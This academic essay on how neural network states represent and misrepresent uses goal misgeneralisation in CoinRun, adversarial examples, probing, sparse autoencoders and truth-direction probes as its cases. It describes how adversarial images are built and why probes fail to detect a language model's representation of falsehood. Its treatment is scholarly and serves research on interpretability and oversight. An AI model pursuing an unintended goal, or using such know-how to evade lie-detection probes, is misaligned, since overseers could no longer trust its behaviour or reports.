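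In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through computer-generated mazes to a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each one. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

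Every target in training was a yellow line, so colour and shape went together in these mazes, as grass and cows did in the confounded set. The test shows that colour influenced the network's behaviour more than shape did, but not that the network made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues count the result as a failure only if the designers wanted the network to seek lines rather than gems. The designers didn't have to decide which they wanted while every yellow object was a line, so their aim can be as indeterminate as the content of the network's states.

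Langosco and colleagues expect networks to pick up whichever features are simpler or suit the training procedure better. The two-input unit shows how training can give one feature more weight even if it predicts the labels no better than the other. Suppose earlier layers register grass more strongly than cows, perhaps because it fills more of the picture, so *g* is 2 when there is grass and *c* is still 1 when there is a cow. On the confounded set, the first step of training raises the cow weight to 0.25 and the grass weight to 0.5, since each change is proportional to the input. The unit's output is then 0.73 for an empty meadow and 0.56 for a cow on a beach.

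This makes it harder to claim that the unit represents grass because training *selected* the response to grass. A response to cows would have matched the labels equally well, and the response to grass grew faster only because its signal was stronger. Neander could still call the unit's response to the meadow accurate, while Millikan could still call it wrong.

Boge avoids the choice by describing what networks can do instead of what their states represent. He argues that networks have *functional concept proxies*, parts that give them abilities like those concepts give people, but that fail in circumstances where a real concept would not. He also describes the reverse of Clever Hans, in which a network succeeds by using features that hold up on new data but that no human recognises. Such a network would do what its designers wanted, although they could not say what its states were about.

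### Features that people cannot see

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a network misclassify it. For instance, faint changes to a photograph of a dog can make a network label it "cat", even though the picture still looks nothing like a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that, rather than simply malfunctioning, the network may be responding to something that really does correlate with cats.

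"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a picture. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robust* if it stays useful even after the worst small alteration an attacker is allowed to make. A useful but *non-robust* feature loses that correlation, or reverses it, under such alterations. Nothing in ordinary training favors robust features. Suppose the outline of an animal appears in 450 of 500 cow pictures and 50 of 500 others, and a faint pattern invisible to people appears in the same number of pictures in each group. If each has its own input to the two-input unit, the first step of training raises both weights by 0.2.

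The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

1. Train an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. Assign each training photograph a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends all the photographs in one class to the same new class.
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the network puts it in the new class. To a person it still shows the original object.
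4. Give the altered photograph the new label, so that what looks like a dog may now have the label "cat".
5. Train a second network on the altered photographs and test it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They also tried a version in which the alterations fooled the first network but not others trained the same way. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would score about 10%.

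| Training photographs | Ilyas and colleagues | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 94.1% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Altered to fool only the first network, random class | not tested | 11.3% |
| Altered to fool only the first network, fixed rule | not tested | 7.8% |

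Almost every label in the altered sets looked wrong to humans, yet the second network learned to recognise real cats. The fixed-rule result is more surprising because, under that rule, visible features predict the training labels very well but indicate the wrong class in the test. A network that learned only those features would get nearly every test photograph wrong.

The objection that the second network merely copied the first has some merit, since the first network's judgements had guided the alterations. But what the second network copied also worked on unaltered photographs, so the first network must have been using features that occur in ordinary photographs.

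If faint patterns in the training images helped to lower the loss, then training favoured responding to them. Suppose a state in the network responds to such a pattern in an altered picture of a dog and pushes the output towards "cat". On Neander's approach, the state may represent the pattern, which is present, so the representation is accurate. On Millikan's, it represents whatever made the output agree with the label during training, presumably a cat, so it misrepresents the dog, just as her frog misrepresents a pellet as food. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because training a classifier doesn't favour tails or ears over equally predictive features. That seems right about the training signal, but it doesn't determine what the state represents.

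Some philosophers have suggested that non-robust features may be *artefacts* rather than patterns in the world or random noise. Artefacts arise from the interaction between the world and an instrument. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn's note stays the same. A listener who thinks the horn has changed is mistaken, but one who understands the effect can use it to estimate the train's speed. Similarly, non-robust features could come from the way networks process pictures, yet still predict the labels.

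Training would favour a useful artefact as readily as any other useful feature, so an artefact could still contribute to a state's function. But if the pattern arises only in the processing, the claim that the state accurately represents a pattern in the scene is weaker, and a more distant content, such as "cat", is more plausible.

One way to look for artefacts is to see whether different kinds of network learn the same feature. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-rule photographs made using one of those designs. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples. This suggests that the designs share some non-robust features, though it doesn't rule out an artefact common to all five.

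### Blind spots in a single network

Some adversarial examples exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than a useful feature. Crawford and colleagues call these *adversarial bugs*. To find them, they trained four more copies of the attacked network with the same data and procedure but different random starting weights, then compared the copies' average output for the original picture with their average output for the altered one. A score of 1 on their scale means that the copies' outputs for the two pictures differ as much as they typically do for unaltered pictures from the two classes. A score near 0 means that the alteration barely affected the copies, so whatever fooled the attacked network was peculiar to it.

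The results depend on how far the attacker may move each colour value. With a limit of 3 steps on a scale of 255, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8. Small attacks therefore often exploit bugs, while larger ones mostly manipulate features that the copies have also learned.

Bugs are also more fragile than ordinary adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured both kinds of picture, as is done to images in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class about 95% of the time, while those built to fool only the attacked network returned to their original class about 86% of the time. The last two rows of the table are consistent with this, since a second network learned almost nothing useful for real photographs from examples of the latter kind.

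An error caused by a bug is easier to judge than one caused by a non-robust feature. Responding to the bug did nothing to lower the loss, so that response doesn't help explain why the network has the state. If a bug in a picture of a dog activates the "cat" state, the picture contains neither a cat nor the faint pattern that goes with cats. The state therefore misrepresents the picture whether it represents cats or that pattern. It would be accurate only if it represented the presence of any of the pixel patterns that activate it.

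Crawford and colleagues think that bugs and non-robust features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, so some cases will have no clear answer. An artefact of the design or training procedure could also be counted as a feature of the data, because their copies shared both and the artefact could appear in all of them.

The two weaknesses respond to different remedies, which suggests that the distinction is real. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* trains a network so that its loss stays low under small changes to its weights. At 3 steps, it cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.1 from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average change needed to manipulate the network's learned features stayed at 0.013, on a scale where the full range of a colour value is 1. *Adversarial training*, in which the network learns from pictures altered to fool it, raised that figure to 0.051.

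Adversarial training also changes what counts as a failure. Responding to a faint pattern now increases the loss whenever an attacker can alter the pattern to mislead the network, so training no longer favours that response. Changing only the photographs is less effective. Ilyas and colleagues made a training set restricted, as far as possible, to robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a network with some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, they found that non-robust features had re-emerged, and the network's accuracy under attack at 8 steps was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. An account of what training favoured therefore has to include the training procedure as well as the photographs and labels.

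### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character must get from the left end of a level to a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues trained an *agent*, a network that chooses actions, on levels where the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. Only the coin earned a reward. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

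Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which is weak evidence that it was pursuing coins, because a crude program that only moved right, with or without jumping, got the coin in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid hazards. In one level it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind the agent. Using a different comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

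Their agent had two parts, a *critic* that estimates future reward and an *actor* that learns to choose actions the critic rates highly. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. If the actor's goal had been to reach the states the critic rated highest, it would have stopped at the wall, but it went through all 114 times it got there. Its behaviour fits the goal "move right" rather than "reach the wall", the goal that fits the critic's estimates.

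The critic's output is the easier of the two to assess. Training compared its estimates with actual rewards, so a high estimate at a wall without a coin is a false prediction. A state inside the critic that responds to walls could still represent the wall correctly, just as a grass unit could correctly represent the grass in a meadow when the network's output is wrong.

The actor may not represent anything in a way that could be false. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, notes that a state can misrepresent only if it attributes a property to something, as perceptions and beliefs do but desires do not. A state that makes the agent run to the right seems closer to a desire, so the question is what the state is supposed to bring about.

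In training, the agent was rewarded only when it reached both the coin and the right end of the level. The coin caused the reward, and reaching an empty corner would have earned nothing. By Millikan's reasoning, the actor's state is therefore for getting coins, and an agent that jumps at a bare wall is failing at its own goal. If we go by what the actor responds to, it has a different goal and is pursuing it well. The term "goal misgeneralisation" suggests the second description, but the experiments don't rule out the first.

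The CoinRun agent has certainly failed by the standard of the training signal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation from *reward misspecification*, in which a system scores well on its training reward while doing something its designers didn't want. The agent scores badly on that reward. The program that gave out rewards in training would give it nothing at the bare wall, so we don't need to guess what a labeller would have said.

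Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing coins outside their usual place. Those levels resemble the 50 pictures in the mixed set that show a cow without grass or grass without a cow, because they reward one candidate without the other. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of a level during training, but never earlier, the agent went on to find coins anywhere in the level. Training can therefore separate two goals without covering every situation in which they differ.

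Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the agent without giving it new rewards. Their proprietary algorithm examined images from 50 new levels and produced two hypotheses about the original reward, one that it was for reaching the right end of the level and the other that it was for reaching the coin. A person then chose the coin, and after further training the agent reached it in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without any human choice, reached it in 65.42%. These are a company's figures for its own product, but the method depends on the training record fitting both hypotheses, which it did whether or not the figures are accurate.

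### When the labels are wrong

In the coin experiment, the training signal was correct but consistent with two goals. A signal can also be wrong. Suppose that the mixed set has 475 pictures with neither cows nor grass, that 40 of these show horses in a stable, and that the two-input unit gets a third input, which is 1 for a horse. The table shows the first step of training with three sets of labels. Where the errors are random, the labellers are assumed to mislabel exactly a tenth of each kind of picture.

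| Labels | Change to cow weight | Change to horse weight |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | +0.25 | −0.02 |
| Wrong for a random tenth of the pictures | +0.20 | −0.016 |
| Wrong for every horse, otherwise correct | +0.25 | +0.02 |

Random errors make the weight changes smaller but do not change their direction. The systematic error reverses the change to the horse weight, even though the pictures are the same. With enough training on the last set of labels, the unit will fire at both horses and cows, and training will have favoured both responses.

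Horses help to explain this unit, whereas they played no part in explaining the woman's state R. A teleological theory therefore seems to give the unit the content "cow or horse", in which case its response to a horse would not be an error. The appeal to function was meant to rule out this disjunction, but here the selection history supports it.

Mendelovici argues that results like this reveal a general weakness in *tracking theories*, which explain content by what a state detects or correlates with under some favoured conditions. She counts the theories of Dretske, Fodor and Millikan among them. Her concern is *reliable misrepresentation*, which is getting things wrong in the same way every time. For example, objects may not have the colours they appear to have. Experiences of red would then be false, but someone could still use them to find a red-looking car in a car park, because the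 car would look the same each time.

Mendelovici doesn't assume that colour experience is reliably mistaken. She argues that a theory of content shouldn't rule this out before anyone has examined the objects. Replies to the disjunction problem need to allow only for occasional error, and they usually do so by identifying some other problem, such as bad light or a setting unlike the ancestral one. A reliable error may occur without any such problem. It can be useful and can come from a strong causal link, and on these theories that makes the state accurate.

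The horse case isn't quite what she has in mind, because most of the unit's firings would still be at cows. A purer case would be a network trained on photographs of houses that people have labelled "haunted" or "not haunted" according to whether the house is old, dark and run-down. If no house is haunted, a state in the trained network that represents houses as haunted would be wrong every time it occurs, even if the network agrees with every label. On a teleological theory, the state would instead have to represent something like "old, dark and run-down", and it would usually be right.

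A defender could accept that result but deny that the state was ever about haunted houses. Mendelovici replies that introspection, behaviour and data about the brain are evidence of what a state represents, as well as what it tracks. For example, people who find a dictionary heavy may wrongly infer that it would be hard to lift on the Moon. One explanation is that they represent heaviness as a property of the book itself, when they are tracking a relation between the book and the Earth.

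Her reply is weaker for a simple classifier. A unit whose only effect is to raise the score for "haunted" plays no part in further inferences, so there is little evidence that it represents anything beyond what it tracks. The output may still mean "haunted", but only because the designers use it that way.

There would be more evidence about what the output means if another system used it. Suppose a farm program takes the output "cow" from the network trained on mislabelled horses and forecasts how much milk the animals will give. In a stable full of horses, its forecasts will be wrong. As with the dictionary, the system recognises the same animals reliably but draws a false conclusion about them. This is a reason to say that the output means "cow" to the program that uses it. A consumer-based theory could agree, provided that the farmers had kept the program because its forecasts were right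 about cows. However, the error then comes with a practical failure, and Mendelovici says that tracking theories can handle only errors of that kind.

Her argument against teleological theories needs some adjustment for networks. She grants that these theories allow reliable error when the environment has changed since selection, but she thinks such errors are unstable, because further selection will bring the content into line with whatever the state now usefully tracks. That may be true of organisms with descendants, but a network with fixed weights undergoes no further selection of this kind. If engineers move a correctly trained cow detector to a dark stable where it classifies every horse as a cow, it can keep making that error for as long as they run it. The error is stable, but it still depends on a change of environment, so it isn't the kind of case she says these theories exclude.

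The three standards of error can disagree in either direction. In each case below, the network answers "cow", and the content of the unit behind that answer is assumed.

| Picture | By the designers' aim | By the training signal | By the unit's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A horse, after training in which every horse had the label "cow" | Wrong | Right | Right, if the content is "cow or horse" |
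| A cow that a labeller marked 0 by accident | Right | Wrong | Right, if the content is "cow" |
| A cow on a beach, where stray pixels set off a grass unit | Right | Right | Wrong, if the content is "grass" |
| An empty meadow, after training on the mixed set | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong if the content is "cow", right if it is "grass" |

The designers can say what they wanted, and the labels are in a file, but filling in the last column requires a theory of content and evidence about the unit. An accuracy score only compares outputs with labels. If the same labellers labelled the test pictures, the horse and the cow on the beach would count as successes, and the labeller's slip would count as the network's error.

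## Can experiments tell which of several candidate contents a state has?

A neuroscientist who wonders whether a nerve cell represents cows or grass can record it in only a limited number of situations and can seldom change its activity precisely. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that researchers can observe and alter an artificial network's activations almost at will, limited only by the computation required. If experiments can settle what any state represents, they should be able to do so in artificial networks.

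### Three conditions and their tests

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from an imagined mistake. A language model called BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This can be true only if something in the model represents parts of speech. Harding gives three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

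1. *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the pattern can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

She offers them as components that Millikan, Neander or Shea could each adopt, not as a complete theory of content. Each component comes with a test.

Researchers test for information with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. They run the network on labelled examples, train the probe on some of the recorded activations, and test it on the rest. If the probe does well in this test, the activations carry the information. However, a very flexible probe might compute the property itself, so researchers often train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can only memorise, and reject that kind of probe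 if it succeeds.

Even a good probe is weak evidence about content. In the mixed set of the cow case, 950 of the 1,000 pictures show either both a cow and grass or neither, so a probe sensitive only to grass would identify cows with 95% accuracy. In the confounded set, it would do so with 100% accuracy. A probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information in a usable format from information that a system actually uses, and a linear probe tests only whether the format is usable.

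To test for use, Harding proposes changing the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give roughly the same results as before. If the network's output then gets worse, it was using the information. The second requirement is needed because the same activations usually carry information about many things. For example, a model might have to supply the verb in "The man with the children … at us". An intervention that removes the information about which nouns are singular might also disrupt the information about the sentence's structure, in which case a wrong verb would be weak evidence that the model was using the information about number.

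The two-input unit illustrates the test. When its signal for grass was twice as strong as its signal for cows, one step of training on the confounded set gave it a cow weight of 0.25 and a grass weight of 0.5. Its output for a cow on grass is 0.78. Replacing the grass signal with its average over the whole set, so that it no longer distinguishes pictures with grass from pictures without, lowers the output to 0.68. Doing the same to the cow signal lowers it only to 0.75. The unit therefore relies more on grass, which could not have been learned from its outputs on the confounded pictures alone.

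The example gets round the confounded set only by assuming that somebody already knows which signal is which. In a real network, researchers would first have to find the two signals. A probe trained on the confounded set can't distinguish them, so researchers would still need a picture of a cow on a beach or an empty meadow. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about text. They say that researchers cannot recover a text's sentiment and topic separately if the two always change together in the available data.

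Harding allows that it may sometimes be "genuinely indeterminate" which of two properties a pattern represents. On this view, that happens when training has correlated the properties and no intervention can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Correlation in the training data alone is not enough. The unit above received perfectly correlated signals, but an engineer could still alter them one at a time.

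Researchers can also copy an activation from one input into the network's processing of another. For example, they can take an activation from an image of an empty meadow, insert it while the network processes an image of a cow on a beach, and check whether the output changes to fit the meadow. Harding points out that this assumes the network represented the meadow correctly, which may be what is in dispute.

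### An error needs a standard

Harding's test for misrepresentation is an intervention that corrects the state. For BERT, it would change the activations until every plausible probe favoured "noun" for the word "waltzes", without changing anything else. If the model then rated the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word.

For the cow unit at an empty meadow, the correction would be to silence the unit. This would lower the score for "cow", which is an improvement by the standard of the labels, so by this test the unit had misrepresented the meadow as containing a cow. But this result depends on choosing "cow" as the property to correct. If we choose "grass", the unit is already right. The test can show that if a state represents cows, it is to blame for a wrong output, but it can't show that the state represents cows.

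It also depends on the choice of task, which Harding treats as a set of inputs with a score for each output. She stipulates the task but acknowledges that a fuller theory would have to explain where it comes from. Many models are pre-trained and fine-tuned with different aims, and people often want to explain performance on tasks the model wasn't trained for. A teleological theory would appeal to history here, but the tests examine only the finished network and would give the same results whatever process had produced its weights.

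| Experiment | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe | What the state indicates | Which correlated property matters, and whether anything uses the information |
| Change the activations | What the consumer does with the state | What the consumer is supposed to achieve |
| Present inputs that separate the candidates | What the producer responds to | Whether a response to the wrong thing is an error |

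*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task, as this approach does, makes claims about a model less general and therefore less useful in explanations. It also drops the third condition, on the grounds that misrepresentation alone explains nothing and so need not be part of a test for representation. That may be reasonable for someone who only wants to find representations, but it removes the condition that matters most for the disjunction problem, since a state with the content "cow or grass" can carry information and be useful without ever being wrong.

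The disjunction problem arises even when researchers test causes instead of correlations. Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs match, meaning that both show identical objects or both show different ones. A simple algorithm would check whether the objects in the first pair are identical, do the same for the second pair, and compare the results. On their account, a network implements this algorithm if its parts can be matched with the algorithm's steps so that interfering with a part has the same effect as interfering with the matching step.

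Suppose a network behaves as the algorithm predicts, except that it treats one pair of different shapes as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents them, but a second algorithm, whose first step checks for "the same, or these two shapes", fits the network perfectly and attributes no error to it. By Geiger and colleagues' definition, the network strictly implements the second algorithm. They conclude that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some descriptions to others that may be more accurate.

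They mention two possible reasons for the preference. The larger system might treat the odd response as a mistake and tend to correct it, or simpler algorithms might generally predict better. Training does correct wrong outputs, but once it ends, something else in the system would have to correct them. Simplicity is more promising for ruling out contents like "cow or horse on a dark night", but it doesn't help to choose between "cow" and "grass", which are equally simple.

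### Cat faces and car fronts

Some units, which researchers call *polysemantic*, respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. In a well-known example, a unit in a picture classifier responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The unit's content seems to be "cat face or car front", and neither response looks like a mistake. A network with such a unit may classify both cats and cars correctly, whereas the woman who saw a horse on a dark night took it for a cow.

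That suggests the unit is not the right vehicle. Early work on picture classifiers suggested that single units stood for attributes such as red or a vertical edge. Many researchers now think that networks store features in *superposition*, as directions in activation space that each involve many units, with more features than units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a part of the network and sometimes for a property of the input, which confuses vehicle with content.

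Two units can hold three features if their activations can be negative. Suppose the units respond to a cat face, a car front and a boat as shown in the table. The next layer can compute a "cat reading" as 0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2, a "car reading" as 0.5 × unit 1 − 0.87 × unit 2, and a "boat reading" as −1 × unit 1.

| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
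| Cat face | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car front | 0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Boat | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Unit 1 is polysemantic, since it responds equally to cats and cars. But if the next layer turns negative numbers into zero, as in many networks, each reading is positive only for its own kind of picture. The features still interfere with each other. A picture with both a cat and a car gives a reading of only 0.5 for each, and when all three things are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is zero. The arrangement therefore works only if the features seldom occur together. A layer with thousands of units has room for a great many almost perpendicular directions, so the interference can be much smaller.

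Whether unit 1 has a disjunctive content depends on how later layers use it. The letter *c* occurs in both "cat" and "car" without meaning "cat or car", because readers combine it with the other letters. If later layers always combine unit 1 with unit 2, unit 1 likewise doesn't mean "cat face or car front". But if a later unit uses unit 1 alone, unit 1's content for that unit could be disjunctive. Outgoing weights and interventions can show whether later units use unit 1 alone or only together with unit 2.

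Some evidence suggests that directions are often better vehicles than individual units. In the experiment with matching pairs, researchers could not find the simple algorithm by sorting a trained network's units into groups, but they found it after rotating the space that the units span, so that each new axis was a mixture of the old ones. Geiger and colleagues regard this rotation as a modest change. They also warn that allowing any mapping between a network and an algorithm would lead to too many claims about what the network represents.

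Superposition makes Harding's test for use harder. In the example, removing the cat direction from the activations for a car front lowers the car reading from 1 to 0.75, so intervening on one property disturbs another. Harding observes that a common method for removing directions inevitably causes such disturbances when there are more properties than dimensions. Small disturbances may not matter, but if they are tolerated, the evidence for a particular content becomes a matter of degree, as she accepts.

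### Looking for the right directions

Nobody gives researchers a list of the directions a network uses. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to find them:

1. Run the original network on a large number of inputs and record the activations of one layer.
2. Turn each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, one for each candidate feature, with no negative numbers allowed.
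3. Rebuild the original activations by giving each feature a direction of length 1, multiplying it by the feature's number, and adding up the results.
4. Train the autoencoder to minimise

 loss = (error in rebuilding the activations)² + λ × (sum of the features' numbers)

5. Look at the inputs for which each feature's number is largest, and describe what they have in common.

The constant λ sets how strongly training penalizes the use of features. In the example with two units, an autoencoder could rebuild the activations for a cat face perfectly with the numbers 1, 0 and 0 for cat, car and boat. It could also do so with 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. The second solution has a larger penalty, so training selects the first.

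By mid-2024, researchers were using the method on models with billions of weights, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Another language model often writes the description in the last step. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that a description may predict when a feature is active without establishing what the feature does in the network, and that such descriptions can get high scores even on random structure.

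Autoencoders seem to turn "cat face or car front" into two features with sensible contents, so the disjunction problem may have arisen partly from looking at the wrong vehicles. However, Williams and colleagues describe *feature splitting*, in which the number and grain of the features depend on how researchers set up the autoencoder. Barez and colleagues also list *feature absorption*, and differences between autoencoders trained from different random starting points, among the method's failures.

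Absorption follows from the penalty. Suppose a layer registers animals along one direction and cows along a perpendicular direction, each with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each must use both for a picture of a cow, and their activations add up to 2. A single feature that points halfway between the two directions can represent the same picture with an activation of about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore incurs a smaller penalty by using a "cow" feature that includes being an animal, and the "animal" feature is inactive whenever there is a cow. The "animal" feature now appears to represent animals other than cows, which is as odd a content as any disjunction.

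The same reduction in penalty explains one kind of splitting. If a layer registers cows and grass along perpendicular directions, a separate feature for "cow on grass" lowers the penalty on 475 pictures in the mixed set. A large autoencoder would probably have such a feature, while a small one would have only "cow" and "grass". In the confounded set, cows and grass never occur separately, so a single feature for both always gives a lower penalty. The features an autoencoder learns therefore depend partly on the pictures researchers show it, even though the network's weights stay the same.

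Williams and colleagues don't find this troubling, because they doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and researchers can likewise choose the features that best serve prediction or control. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) hold the opposite view, that each network has a single underlying explanation in terms of its learned structures and that researchers can describe it more or less faithfully. So far, the pluralist view of Williams and colleagues fits the evidence on splitting better. But if the choice of vehicle depends on a researcher's interests, and content depends on the vehicle, then content depends on the researcher's interests too. That is hard to reconcile with a theory meant to explain content without relying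 on anyone's interpretation.

If researchers can choose any direction, they can find a vehicle for every candidate content. In the two-input unit with signals of equal strength, the sum of the cow and grass signals is 2 for a cow on grass, 1 for a cow or grass alone, and 0 for neither. A cutoff at 0.5 gives a detector for "cow or grass", and a cutoff at 1.5 gives one for "cow on grass". "Cow" and "grass" each have their own direction.

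We can narrow the choice by asking which direction the output depends on. Early in training on the mixed set, when the two weights are nearly equal, the output depends on something close to the sum. Later it depends almost entirely on the cow signal. This shows that the vehicle changes during training, but not whether a response to an empty meadow along the direction in use is an error. Better vehicles can rule out "cat face or car front", where two features share a unit, but not "cow or grass", where a single direction responds to both.

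### Directions for truth

A *language model* is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Several groups have claimed that such models contain a direction that represents whether a statement is true. If so, people could use it to find out when a model says something it represents as false. But true statements also tend to be widely believed, likely to occur as text, and approved of by people who rate a model's answers. To find out which of these four properties a direction represents, researchers need statements that have some of them but not others. The entries below are rough judgements.

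| Statement | True | Widely believed | Likely as text | Approved by raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scandium has the atomic number of 21. | Yes | Most people have no view | Yes | Yes, if they check |
| The hyena does not have a freshwater habitat. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Humans have five senses. | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Your plan has no weaknesses (of a plan with several). | No | No | Perhaps | Perhaps, if they made the plan |

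Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested probes for truth on LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 33 billion weights. They followed a method by Azaria and Mitchell, who had collected 6,084 statements, about half true, on animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. Levinstein and Herrmann added 10,000 statements about capitals. They recorded the activations at the end of each statement in three late layers, trained probes on all topics but one, and tested them on the remaining topic. Accuracy ranged from 69% for elements to 97% for capitals, though the capitals overlapped with the cities in the training data.

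This is better evidence than a test on familiar topics, because facts a probe had learned about animals wouldn't help it classify sentences about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the accuracy in each layer; guessing would score about 50%.

| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
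|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts, no negations in training | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts, negations about companies in training | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated statements about companies, no negations in training | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated statements about companies, negated facts in training | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

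A probe that recognised truth should do about as well on negated facts as on the originals, roughly 83% in the last layer, whereas one that ignored the word "not" would get nearly all of its former successes wrong and score about 17%. The probe scored 41%, as expected if it ignored "not" in nearly two-thirds of the sentences. So it probably responded in part to whether the subject and the description belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without a "not". That is closer to "likely as text" than to "true", although Levinstein and Herrmann say only that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets.

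The later probes were trained on every scientific fact in its original form and on 550 negated sentences about companies, but they still did little better than guessing. These probes didn't detect a state that represents truth in LLaMA, though it may still have one. The probes were small neural networks, so the experiment didn't test whether a single direction would have generalised better.

Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that uses no labels. It relies on pairs of statements, one the negation of the other, and trains a probe to give the members of each pair numbers that add up to 1 and lie close to 0 and 1. If *p* is the probe's number for a statement and *q* its number for the negation, the loss for the pair is

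(1 − *p* − *q*)² + (the smaller of *p* and *q*)²

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, but only 62.1% for GPT-J, the one model in their study with the same general design as LLaMA. In Levinstein and Herrmann's version, which used simple sentences, the probes achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, because it had learned to detect the word "not". Such a probe gets the same loss as one that detects truth, since both give opposite outputs for the two sentences in each pair.

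More elaborate pairs might prevent that failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that no test of consistency can single out truth. For example, every statement either has or lacks the property of being both true and commonly believed, so the two probabilities add up to 1, just as they do for truth. Later work has looked at more kinds of sentence. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for instance, examines truth directions across logical transformations and question answering. A direction that worked for all of these would detect more than familiar combinations of words, but it could still represent what people widely believe, because people who believe a statement generally disbelieve its negation.

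The labels used to train a probe create a different difficulty. They have to be correct, so researchers use statements whose truth they can be sure of, and those are mostly statements that people agree on. Levinstein and Herrmann list other contents that would fit their data as well as "true" does, including "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and the explicit disjunction "true or asserted in textbooks". They compare this to a picture classifier trained only on cows on grass and camels on sand.

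Truth is harder to test than the cow case in one respect, because anyone can photograph a cow on a beach, but nobody can supply a labelled set of true statements that the best-informed people reject. Researchers can separate "true" from "widely believed" by collecting popular misconceptions, on which experts and the public disagree. But such tests cannot rule out the candidate "what a well-informed labeller would accept", just as they could not rule out "picture that a labeller would mark 1" for the cow unit.

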